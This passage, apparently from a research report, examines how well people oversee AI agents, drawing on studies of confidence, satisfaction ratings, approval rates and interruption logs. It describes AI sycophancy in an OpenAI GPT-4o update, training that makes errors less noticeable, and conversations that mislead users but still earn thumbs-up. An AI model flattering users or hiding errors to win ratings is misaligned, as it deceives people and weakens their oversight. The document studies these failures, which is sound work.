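Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, partly because repairing code takes time. Time is hard to compare across tasks. Participants spent longer on the class times than on the charges, but only one fixed the class times, while nine fixed the charges. An employer who used a single time cutoff, such as seven minutes, would mostly learn which task people did.

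Pauses in typing were another sign of success. When participants fixed the error, they had spent 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% when they missed it, a large difference of 1.29 standard deviations. They may have been reading the code or thinking about unusual cases. Typing speed, amount deleted and cursor movement did not distinguish successes from misses. A monitoring tool that counted activity could therefore rate a careful reader as disengaged. But people also stop typing when they step away from the computer, so pauses would be harder to interpret outside a laboratory.

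The gaze data were unreliable. Across all participants, people made fewer fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) when they caught an error than when they missed one, at 147 per minute compared with 167. But the 16 people who caught one error and missed the other made about seven more fixations per minute for the error they caught. The overall pattern may therefore reflect differences between people rather than between careful and careless checking.

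The smartwatch's heart and breathing measures did not reliably distinguish successes from misses, or correct code from faulty code. They mostly showed participants becoming calmer as the session went on. The glasses also recorded a pulse signal, but it was too noisy to use.

### After feedback or a visible failure

After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had performed. They fixed 10 of 36 silent errors (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. They made an extra check in about 92% of tasks in both rounds, but the share of tasks in which they recognized the error rose from 31% to 54%.

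Participants' average confidence on these tasks barely changed, falling from 4.17 to 4.09, while the share of errors they fixed nearly doubled. An employer who tracked confidence would have missed that improvement. The feedback may not explain all of it, because everyone received feedback and also had more practice by the second round. The three conditions also came in the same order in both rounds, which some participants may have noticed.

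Visible failures had no clear overall effect on how often participants fixed silent errors. Participants fixed 40% of silent errors when that round's visible failure had come earlier and 39% when it came later. They fixed 12 of 24 (50%) when the silent error came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. A failure may make people more careful until the next success reassures them.

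This is a weak basis for a general rule, because the 9% comes from only six people. The counts are also slightly inconsistent, since the two groups had 13 successes in total but 40% of 35 tasks is 14. If the missing success belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate would double to 18%.

### What carries over to ordinary work

The 39% success rate depends heavily on which errors the researchers planted. It might have been near 75% if all six errors had resembled the ignored refunds, or near 8% if all six had resembled the merged classes. The weakness of confidence as evidence depends less on the success rate. If users fix 75% of some kind of error, confidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.26 would raise the chance of a fix to only 79%, though the ratio could differ for other errors.

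The tasks were also short, and one participant said they "felt low stakes". People might check more carefully if a mistake could cost them money. But two-thirds of the tasks began with faulty code, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so users of a reliable agent could do worse. They would also review much more than one function at a time.

### Programmers judging assertions

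Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy using a larger set of errors. An assertion is a line of code that states something that must be true, such as that a list is in order. Some researchers have proposed that people review AI-written assertions instead of reading all of an AI's code. The study asked 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, to judge whether AI-written assertions correctly described what a function does. The assertions came from 26 functions, each with one correct and one incorrect version.

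Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the rate expected from random guessing. Their average confidence was between 3.98 and 4.14 on a 0-to-5 scale, whether the assertion was right or wrong and whether or not they had judged it correctly.

One function returns the items that two lists have in common, without duplicates. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right result is [1], but the incorrect assertion requires [1, 1]. Only 10% of participants rejected it, while 92% accepted the correct version. The incorrect assertion includes the common items and the sorting, so it appears to match the function's description at a glance. The error shows only in an example with a repeated number, just as the error in the charges shows only when there is a refund.

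Kaufman and colleagues suggest that people may be biased toward accepting an AI's work, or that errors may be harder to confirm than correct statements. Signal detection theory offers a rough way to compare these explanations. Participants' detection rate of 49% and false-alarm rate of 26% give a sensitivity of about 0.6 and a criterion slightly on the side of acceptance. Moving the criterion to the midpoint would raise the detection rate only to 62%, and the false-alarm rate to 38%. Reluctance to reject was therefore part of the problem, but participants mostly had trouble telling good assertions from bad ones.

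Participants took 123 seconds on average to catch an incorrect assertion, compared with 97 seconds to wrongly accept one. Because nobody had to repair anything, the difference supports the idea that closer examination, and not just repair work, explains some of the extra time in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

Some assertions came with an explanatory comment. Comments did not improve accuracy overall, even when they were precise. When a comment left out part of what the assertion required, participants were more confident than with no comment (4.25 against 3.99), but they judged only 54% of assertions correctly, compared with 63% without a comment. This drop in accuracy is small enough that it may be due to chance, but these incomplete comments gave participants no good reason to be more confident.

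Participants did better on a narrower question. When they rated how completely each assertion covered the function's behavior, they gave correct assertions 2.66 on average and incorrect ones 2.35. This modest difference suggests that asking about a specific property of the work can reveal information that a confidence rating misses.

The functions were short, and older models wrote the assertions. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones aren't necessarily easier to recognize. More experienced programmers were no more accurate, unlike in the agent experiment, so expertise may help less when people judge an isolated statement than when they can run and edit the code.

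### Trusting a plan that fails

People also have trouble judging an agent's work before it starts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) had 248 people use an agent for everyday tasks in a simulation. One group of 63 could neither edit the agent's plan nor step in while the agent carried it out. The researchers asked them whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The table compares their answers with how often the agent succeeded for that group.

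| Task | Participants who trusted the plan | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 81% | 6% |

On each task, between 79% and 94% of participants trusted the plan, although the success rate ranged from 0% to 98% across tasks. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it skipped one of them. A newcomer could hardly be expected to foresee this, even after a tutorial. The plan for the trip to Japan was sound, but the agent usually picked an itinerary that didn't fit the request. Trusting that plan was reasonable, but users still needed to check the result.

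Across all participants, confidence in a plan correlated at only 0.14 with the plan's quality, but at −0.53 with how risky the task seemed. People's confidence therefore reflected the kind of task much more than the quality of the plan. The agent used GPT-3.5, so its failure rates are out of date, but we can still learn about the people judging it from the mismatch between their trust and its success.

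Using an AI may reverse the usual link between confidence and performance. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people who declined an AI's advice gave more complete answers when they were more confident. Among those who requested the advice, the more confident people gave less complete answers. Compared with people who declined the advice, they were also less likely to add information that the AI had left out. But participants chose whether to ask for advice, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

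### Feeling effort and making it

A better display can raise people's confidence more than it improves their checking. *HANSEL* (2026) tested an interface that shows the web pages behind an agent's answer and highlights the relevant parts. Fourteen people checked eight answers, half of them wrong, and corrected any they thought were mistaken. They used the new interface for four answers and an ordinary one, with the agent's answer and source links, for the other four.

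| | Ordinary interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 |
| Correct final answers | 42 of 56 | 46 of 56 |
| Correct final answers when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Average time for a correct final answer | 168 s | 130 s |

Confidence rose by more than a point, but the small gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw a similar rise in confidence, but their participants did not catch more errors. Both studies had too few participants to rule out a real improvement in accuracy.

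When participants reached a correct answer, they reported less effort with the new interface, and they did finish sooner. The interface had saved them from hunting for the evidence, so their lower effort was not a sign of carelessness or worse oversight.

People can also work harder without noticing. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, had 20 computer science students read short pieces of Java code, sometimes with a chatbot's help, and then answer questions about them. Every few seconds, a small motor on the student's shoulder or arm vibrated, and the student pressed a button when they felt it. Slower responses indicate that the main task takes more attention. Students' reaction times were 11.2% longer when they had the chatbot, but how they rated their own workload did not change.

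The extra effort did not measurably improve understanding, although most students scored so well that there was little room for improvement. The effort may have gone into writing questions and comparing the chatbot's answers with the code. Half of the students rarely or never used such tools, so regular users might find the same work less demanding. White and colleagues excluded the periods when students were typing, so typing alone does not explain the slower responses. Reaction times were still 6.9% longer during the questions that followed, when the chatbot was no longer available.

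## What goes wrong when satisfaction is used as a safety metric

Companies can find out whether people liked an agent more easily than whether they supervised it well. They can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, or post-task surveys that collect scores like the law firm manager's 5 out of 5. Retention, the share of users who still use a product after some period, is a sign of satisfaction that doesn't require asking users anything. Companies can also collect preference ratings, in which a person sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers can use many of these ratings to train a preference model, which predicts what people will prefer, and then train an AI to produce answers that the preference model scores highly.

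These measures influence which AI people get. OpenAI tests possible ChatGPT updates on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Mitchell and colleagues note that developers often evaluate agents by similar signals, including how often users disapprove.

Surveys of current users can overstate even satisfaction, because they leave out people who quit. Suppose 100 people start using an agent, 30 find serious errors and leave, and 63 of the remaining 70 say they are satisfied. The survey would show 90% satisfaction, though only 63% of the people who tried the agent are still satisfied users. Retention data would show that 30 people had left, but not why.

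### From satisfied users to safe oversight

A company that treats high satisfaction as evidence of safe oversight is assuming that:

1. users who give high scores had a good experience;
2. users who had a good experience received work without serious errors;
3. users who received work without serious errors supervised the agent well.

Choice-supportive bias makes satisfaction scores a less accurate record of the user's experience. Silent errors go unnoticed, so that experience can be pleasant even when the work is wrong, as it was for the law firm's manager who read that the December accounts agreed. Outcome bias leads users to treat good work as proof of good supervision, when the agent may simply have made no mistakes.

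Changing when users are surveyed doesn't solve the problem. If a company asks right after the task, users' memories have had little time to change, but few errors may have been discovered. If it waits three months, some errors will have been discovered, but users will have forgotten much of what they did and will know how things turned out.

### Why more ratings don't help

Averaging many users' satisfaction ratings cancels out their errors only if the errors go in different directions, but most of them push ratings up. People who chose the agent tend to remember it favorably, and users can't lower their ratings for mistakes they didn't notice.

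Let $q$ be the average score users would give if they remembered everything accurately and knew about every error. Let $b$ be the average amount by which the distortions raise scores, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of individual scores. If $n$ users respond independently, their average score will fall in this range 95% of the time:

$$q + b \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose the true score $q$ is 3.5 on a five-point scale, the bias $b$ is 0.5 and the standard deviation $\sigma$ is 1. With 100 users, the average rating will usually be between 3.8 and 4.2, and with 10,000, between 3.98 and 4.02. The extra 9,900 ratings make the company much more certain of the average, but it is still about half a point too high.

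If $b$ were the same for every agent, a company could still use the scores to compare agents. Assigning agents to users at random helps, because then neither agent benefits from having been chosen. But an agent whose errors are harder to notice can still score higher than a better one, and a larger sample would only make the company more confident in the wrong ranking.

### A survey linking oversight and satisfaction

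In one survey, people who were more satisfied with a chatbot also tended to report more oversight of it. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, asked 153 people, most of them students who used chatbots daily, how far they agreed with statements about overseeing a chatbot and being satisfied with it. A combined score for four oversight statements correlated with satisfaction at 0.51, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

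The table breaks this down by statement. The likelihood ratios are calculated from the correlations, assuming bell-shaped distributions. They show how much more common above-average satisfaction would be among people with above-average oversight scores than among everyone else:

$$LR = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(r)/\pi}{\tfrac{1}{2} - \arcsin(r)/\pi}$$

| What respondents said about themselves | Correlation with satisfaction, $r$ | Implied likelihood ratio |
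|---|---|---|
| They often ask the chatbot to rephrase or improve an answer | 0.48 | 1.9 |
| They prefer to approve automatic actions first | 0.39 | 1.7 |
| They feel comfortable telling the chatbot it is wrong | 0.38 | 1.7 |
| They double-check information before acting on it | 0.21 | 1.3 |
| All four combined | 0.51 | 2.0 |

Even if everyone had described themselves perfectly, knowing that someone was more satisfied than average would raise the chance that they were in the more careful half from 50% to only 67%. The statement about double-checking is the closest to effective oversight, but it is the least correlated with satisfaction. When Pyae instead used a measure based on how people's answers ranked, that correlation fell to 0.10 and could easily have been due to chance. Two of the other statements are about what people prefer or feel comfortable doing, and someone can prefer to approve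 an agent's actions but still have auto-approve switched on.

The survey also has common-method variance, meaning answers can be related because researchers collected them the same way. Some people tend to choose high numbers, and some like to present themselves as both competent and content. If such a tendency accounts for a quarter of the variation in each of two answers, the answers will correlate at 0.25 even if nothing else connects them.

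Common-method variance can also hide a relationship. Pyae's main finding was that people who trusted chatbots more were no less likely to say they double-checked (correlation 0.01). The correlation became −0.12 after Pyae removed five people who had given the same answer to all ten rating questions. The new correlation is still small enough to be chance, but the change shows that a few careless respondents can noticeably shift a result. The correlations between satisfaction and the three more active kinds of oversight remained without those five people.

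For a general habit of choosing high numbers to explain the whole 0.51, it would have to account for about half of the variation in both scores, which seems unlikely. Some of the relationship is probably real. But it is a relationship between two things people say about themselves, and it tells us surprisingly little about what they do. Call satisfaction $S$, reported oversight $R$ and actual checking $C$. The lowest possible correlation between satisfaction and actual checking is

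$$r_{SC} = r_{SR}\,r_{RC} - \sqrt{(1 - r_{SR}^2)(1 - r_{RC}^2)}$$

If people's reports of checking correlate with their actual checking at 0.5, the correlation between satisfaction and actual checking could be as low as −0.49. People who checked more could tend to be less satisfied, and the survey would still have found its 0.51 correlation between satisfaction and reported checking. To rule out a negative relationship, the reports would have to correlate with actual checking at more than 0.86. Pyae had no record of what respondents did, and recommends collecting one in future studies.

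Another result from the survey counts against using satisfaction as a safety metric. While 78% of respondents had an average satisfaction score of at least 4 out of 5, only 45% gave a 4 or 5 for how much control they felt they had. Many people were evidently satisfied without feeling that they had much control, which is one of the four components of effective oversight.

### High ratings for harmful conversations

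Users sometimes rate an AI highly when it is harming them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that it could be "disempowering" users, defined as leading them to false beliefs, to value judgments that aren't really theirs, or to actions that conflict with their values. In one pattern, people repeatedly asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and seemed to send whatever Claude wrote.

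The most common severe risk, that of distorting someone's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations in the main sample. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds of harm got a thumbs up more often than average.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Ratings were still above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their values or taken on a judgment that wasn't theirs. Sharma and colleagues explain the difference by regret, which was often part of the evidence for the last two kinds of harm. Some users had sent messages that Claude drafted and then said things like "I regretted it instantly". People who had come to believe a conspiracy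 theory mostly went on believing it, so they had no reason to complain.

Satisfaction ratings fell only when users recognized the harm. Harm they didn't notice left the ratings high, just as a silent error in a spreadsheet triggers no warning.

The study doesn't show that users prefer to be disempowered. People rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious Claude. Users who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and the AI classifier that flagged the conversations makes mistakes. Chatting about a relationship is also very different from supervising an agent. But the same pattern appeared in every subject area studied, so it doesn't seem to come from a few topics where people rate generously.

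Experiments on sycophancy, an AI's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, give firmer evidence about users' preferences. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people trusted a sycophantic model more and were more inclined to use it again, although it could worsen their judgment. These effects held across different scenarios and kinds of people.

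An agent can flatter its user by making their supervision look adequate. Suppose one agent tells the law firm's manager that the accounts agree and thanks them for their clear instructions. Another says that it can't tell how to treat $23,500 of attorneys' fees until someone opens an addendum. The second message is far more useful for oversight, but it gives the manager more work at the end of the day. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to stop them from relying on AI too much. If they do, a company that chose features by user satisfaction would tend to remove the ones that make people check the agent's work.

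### When ratings become a training target

The problem gets worse when developers train an AI to earn better ratings, because an agent can draw fewer complaints either by making fewer errors or by making errors that users are less likely to notice. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in 1,000 tasks and users complain about the 40% they notice. Complaints would fall from 40 to 20 if training cut the number of errors to 50, but also if the agent still made 100 errors and users noticed only 20% of them.

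| | Errors | Share that users notice | Complaints | Errors left in the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 40% | 40 | 60 |
| After training that halves the errors | 50 | 40% | 20 | 30 |
| After training that makes errors half as noticeable | 100 | 20% | 20 | 80 |

Both kinds of training halve the number of complaints, so a developer who looked only at complaints would think they worked equally well. But one leaves 30 errors in the work, while the other leaves 80, which is more than there were before training. If a confident summary gets a better rating than one that lists doubts, training on ratings will produce more confident summaries, even if the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone.

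Mitchell and colleagues describe how this could become a feedback loop. A tired user approves a plan because it reads well, and the developer counts the approval as a success and trains the agent on it. The agent's plans become easier to skim, so users look at them even less closely. Mitchell and colleagues don't present an experiment showing that this has happened. They accept training on users' preferences only if someone audits the approvals against independent measures of oversight.

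OpenAI has described a case in which ratings used in training probably helped make a model sycophantic. In April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score different qualities of an answer, such as whether it is correct, safe and well liked. For this update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

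The same sort of data then helped the update pass review. OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy then. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

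OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, it could see from early usage and other signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI made several changes at once, so its early assessment doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. It shows more clearly that, in the review, a favorable user test outweighed the doubts of people asked to look for problems. The test couldn't have settled those doubts, because a flattering model is likely to do well in it. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over behavioral problems even when user tests look good, and to add tests for sycophancy.

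OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and said the company would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with harms that people come to regret, such as a rash message to a former partner, but not with an error that stays hidden in a firm's accounts for years.

Training on human preferences doesn't always make things worse. Sharma and colleagues generated 32 answers to each of 360 prompts written to draw out disempowering answers, then scored them with one of Anthropic's preference models. Choosing the highest-scoring answers made disempowerment neither much more nor much less common. Anthropic had trained that model to favor honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, which may have prevented the kind of drift OpenAI saw.

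### Feeling faster

People can also misjudge something as concrete as whether an AI saves them time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in large software projects they knew well. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI.

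Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when they could use AI.

The task times also came from the developers' own reports, and the researchers used screen recordings to check that the developers had followed the rules. Becker and colleagues could therefore detect the slowdown from reports of a simple fact, collected for each task and compared across randomly assigned conditions. The developers were misled when they estimated AI's overall effect, because they had to imagine how long the same work would have taken without it. Users face the same difficulty in judging whether an agent was well supervised, because they have to imagine what would have happened if it had made a serious mistake.

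*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, begun in August 2025 with newer tools, whose estimates no longer show a slowdown. For the ten developers who returned from the first trial, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut working time by 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

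METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger, because the developers who liked AI most were the hardest to study. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made developers choosier too. METR concluded that the experiment was an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI and began redesigning it.

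The second experiment therefore makes it more plausible that developers who feel faster today really are faster, but it doesn't make their earlier estimates right. A developer who said "AI saves me time" in both years may have been wrong in 2025 and right in 2026, and nobody could have detected the change from those answers.

METR has since tried other ways to measure the benefit. In one, a language model read 5,305 transcripts from seven of METR's technical staff and estimated how long the work would have taken without AI (METR, 2026). The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to about 13 depending on the person, and METR treats these estimates as a soft upper limit on the real gain.

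In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent thought AI made them three times as fast, but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could see public results of the work for only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

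METR's survey asked about value in several ways, and people's answers were moderately consistent. METR acknowledges that this consistency doesn't show whether the answers are true. Someone with an inflated idea of how much AI helps will give inflated answers to every version of the question, and common-method variance is a problem in Pyae's survey for much the same reason.

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic cited a staff survey to support its argument that there was very little risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the survey gave little evidence either way, because of its small sample, its framing, its coarse questions and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was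 very low, based on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Although the survey was about the model's abilities rather than how well people supervised it, expecting too much from self-reports is a similar mistake.

### What satisfaction data are good for

Users are still worth asking, because only they know what they wanted, and an agent can do a task correctly but in a way that is no use to them. They also know what annoyed them and how much effort it took to check the work. This matters for safety, because people who find approval requests unbearable may turn on auto-approve or click through without reading. A log might show that someone approved 60 requests in an afternoon, but the user can explain that 55 of them were about trivial changes.

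METR makes a similar case for its own survey. Surveys are cheap, cover many kinds of work and can raise questions that experiments can't. In one sentence, a developer can describe an agent failure that no researcher had thought to test for.

Complaints are especially useful. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and user feedback was among the signals that led it to withdraw the GPT-4o update. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, interactions involving the kinds of harm that people regretted did get low ratings. Some complaints will be unfair, such as one from a user irritated that the agent stopped to ask a sensible question, so a company has to investigate them. But it can find out whether a complaint was justified, which is much harder with a rating of 5 and no comment.

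The value of satisfaction data therefore depends on the question a company wants to answer.

| Question | How much satisfaction data can help |
|---|---|
| Did the user get what they wanted? | A lot, as far as the user can judge the result |
| What was slow, confusing or annoying? | A lot, especially if users can add comments |
| Is checking the agent too much work? | A lot, if the survey asks about it separately |
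| Did anything go visibly wrong? | A complaint is a good sign that it did, but silence means little |
| Which of two agents leaves fewer errors in the work? | Little, unless users notice a similar share of each agent's errors |
| Would the user have caught a serious error? | Very little |

The market will probably correct satisfaction metrics eventually for failures that users discover and can trace to the agent, because people abandon agents that keep letting them down. But the law firm may never discover its misfiled $23,500, or may discover it so late that it blames the bookkeeper.

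A company can use complaints to look for errors that other users missed. Suppose 200 law firms use the same agent for their monthly accounts, and one careful accountant complains that it ignored the addendum to a bill. The agent has probably made the same mistake elsewhere, so the company should check similar accounts at the other 199 firms, including those that gave the agent a satisfaction score of 5.

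## What logs of approval, interruption and checking can measure

A company that can record what users did doesn't have to ask them how they supervised an agent. A log can store each request the agent made, the user's answer and the time of both. Neither choice-supportive bias nor outcome bias can distort that record. For the law firm's December accounts, the log would show that the manager read the final message, opened none of the bills and gave a 5.

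That log looks bad partly because we already know about the misfiled $23,500. Without such knowledge, most of what a log records is compatible with both good and poor oversight. The table lists the main measures. (A turn is the work an agent does between one message from the user and the next.)

| What the log shows | How good oversight could produce it | How poor oversight could produce it |
|---|---|---|
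| High approval rate: the user approves most of the agent's requests | The requests were reasonable | The user approved them without reading |
| Frequent auto-approve use | The user limited the agent's access beforehand | The user was tired of being asked |
| Many interruptions per turn | The user was watching and saw a mistake | The user got impatient |
| Long time before approval | The user was reading | The user was at lunch |
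| Many files or steps opened | The user examined the evidence | The user opened the wrong ones |
| Many tests run | The user tested likely faults | The user reran an example that was bound to pass |
| Many corrections made | The user found the agent's errors | The user changed the wording and missed the errors |

In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, longer times and more typing pauses were associated with success, but the researchers knew which code was faulty and could see that the participants were at their desks.

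Logs also omit checks that users make elsewhere. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with its model Claude for signs of skilled use. When Claude produced something like a document or an app, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question its reasoning. The polished work may have made them less careful. But they may also have tested the app or shown the draft to a colleague, which wouldn't appear in the conversation. Only 11 of the 24 behaviors in Anthropic's framework are visible in the conversations.

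Checking an agent's finished work is also different from checking the actions that produced it. An agent can read a file of passwords without leaving any sign in the code it writes. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These are self-reports, but developers have little reason to say they review less closely than they do.

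### One approval rate, two explanations

Suppose the managers of two law firms each review 200 ledger entries proposed by an agent and approve 190 of them. Both have an approval rate of 95%, even though one manager may have an excellent agent and reject its few mistakes while the other hardly reads the entries.

Let $e$ be the share of entries that are wrong, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. Then

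$$\text{approval rate} = 1 - \left[\,e\,d + (1-e)\,f\,\right]$$

An approval rate of 95% means only that the manager rejected 5% of entries. If the manager never rejects a correct entry, it could be that 5% of entries are wrong and the manager catches them all, or that half are wrong and the manager catches a tenth of the errors.

A rise from 95% to 99% is just as ambiguous, because the agent may have improved or the manager may be catching fewer of its errors.

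### Approval rates for Claude Code

Anthropic has published two approval rates for its coding agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a rate of 93%, without a period, sample or method. The post explains auto mode, a new setting in which an AI classifier, instead of the user, decides whether each risky action may go ahead. Anthropic announced the setting on March 24 in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In August, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave a rate of 97%.

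The increase might mean that the agent had improved, that users had become less attentive or that Anthropic had counted different requests. An approval rate depends on which requests reach the user. For example, a user who rejects 15 of 1,000 requests has an approval rate of 98.5%. If the user then writes a rule that lets 900 routine commands run without asking, and still rejects the same 15 requests, the rate falls to 85%, although the user's judgment hasn't changed. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands, which are instructions to the computer's operating system.

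Anthropic suspects that many users approve requests by reflex, and notes that users of the same product reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. These rejections show that users are willing to say no. But even a careful user would approve far more commands than plans, because most commands are safe and routine, as Anthropic acknowledges, and a user may reject a sound plan if they prefer another approach.

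A test with a known answer is more informative. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. If users approve 97% of ordinary requests and 86.4% of dangerous ones, an approval is only about 1.12 times as likely for an ordinary request as for a dangerous one (0.97/0.864). An approval would then be almost no evidence that the command was safe.

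That ratio combines real users with paid testers, who might have been more careful if their own files had been at stake. Anthropic also published the test to justify making auto mode the default. But other research supports the same conclusion. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Participants explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's authority.

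The log measure that did relate to detection in Anthropic's test was the number of requests a tester had already seen. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of this drop could come from differences between testers, because people who click quickly may get through more requests. Still, a company could use the count to decide when a user needs a break from approving requests.

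Sometimes even an attentive user can't make an informed decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 incident reports and found 31 in which the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. One command ran a setup script, which looks routine, but the script could contain anything. The log would still record an approval. Auto-approve played a part in about 80 other reports. This count doesn't show how dangerous the setting is, because people don't file reports when auto-approve causes no trouble.

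### What experienced users do differently

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, is the largest study of how supervision changes with experience. Its most interesting result concerns two measures that seem to conflict:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approve | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
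| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic attributes the rise in interruptions to a change in how users supervise as they gain experience. Beginners approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to stop the agent midway. Experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, the rise suggests that people who turn on auto-approve are still watching, and a user can oversee an agent well without approving every step.

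This explanation is plausible, and auto-approval doesn't prove neglect. But other explanations fit the same figures, and Anthropic itself mentions two. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Beginners may also have been approving actions one by one only because they hadn't changed Claude Code's default setting, which at the time was to ask about each action.

Longer turns could also raise the interruption rate per turn. Suppose users have a 1% chance of interrupting at each action, however experienced they are. They would interrupt about 5% of five-action turns and about 9% of nine-action turns. If experienced users give the agent longer jobs, they could interrupt more turns without watching any more closely.

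The two averages also don't show that the same people are both auto-approving and interrupting. If users never interrupted the agent in the 40% of sessions with auto-approve on, where it had the most freedom, but interrupted 15% of turns in the other 60%, the overall rate would still be 9% (assuming that sessions had similar numbers of turns). The comparison leaves out people who stopped using the product before reaching 750 sessions, and they may have supervised it differently from the start.

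Many interruptions have little to do with errors. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone.

To choose between these explanations, we would need to know which turns contained errors. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 turns contain a serious error, and beginners interrupt 50 turns and stop 30 of these errors. If experienced users interrupt 90 turns, their oversight is twice as effective as beginners' if they stop 60 serious errors, but less effective if they stop only 20. The published interruption rate would be 9% in both cases.

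Anthropic regards both fewer interventions by its own staff and more interruptions by its customers as good signs. Among staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Both judgments may be right, but for customers Anthropic had only their behavior to go on, while for staff it also had Claude's estimate of success, which doubled on the hardest tasks over the same period.

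Counting only interruptions also misses most of the objections people make to an agent's work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The developers interrupted 4.5% of turns. They pushed back in other ways, such as correcting the agent or reporting a failure, in 45.7% of turns, about ten times as often.

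Auto-approve use has become harder to interpret since February, because in August Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. A user whose agent now runs without asking for approval may never have opened the settings, and a classifier is checking the agent's actions in the background.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

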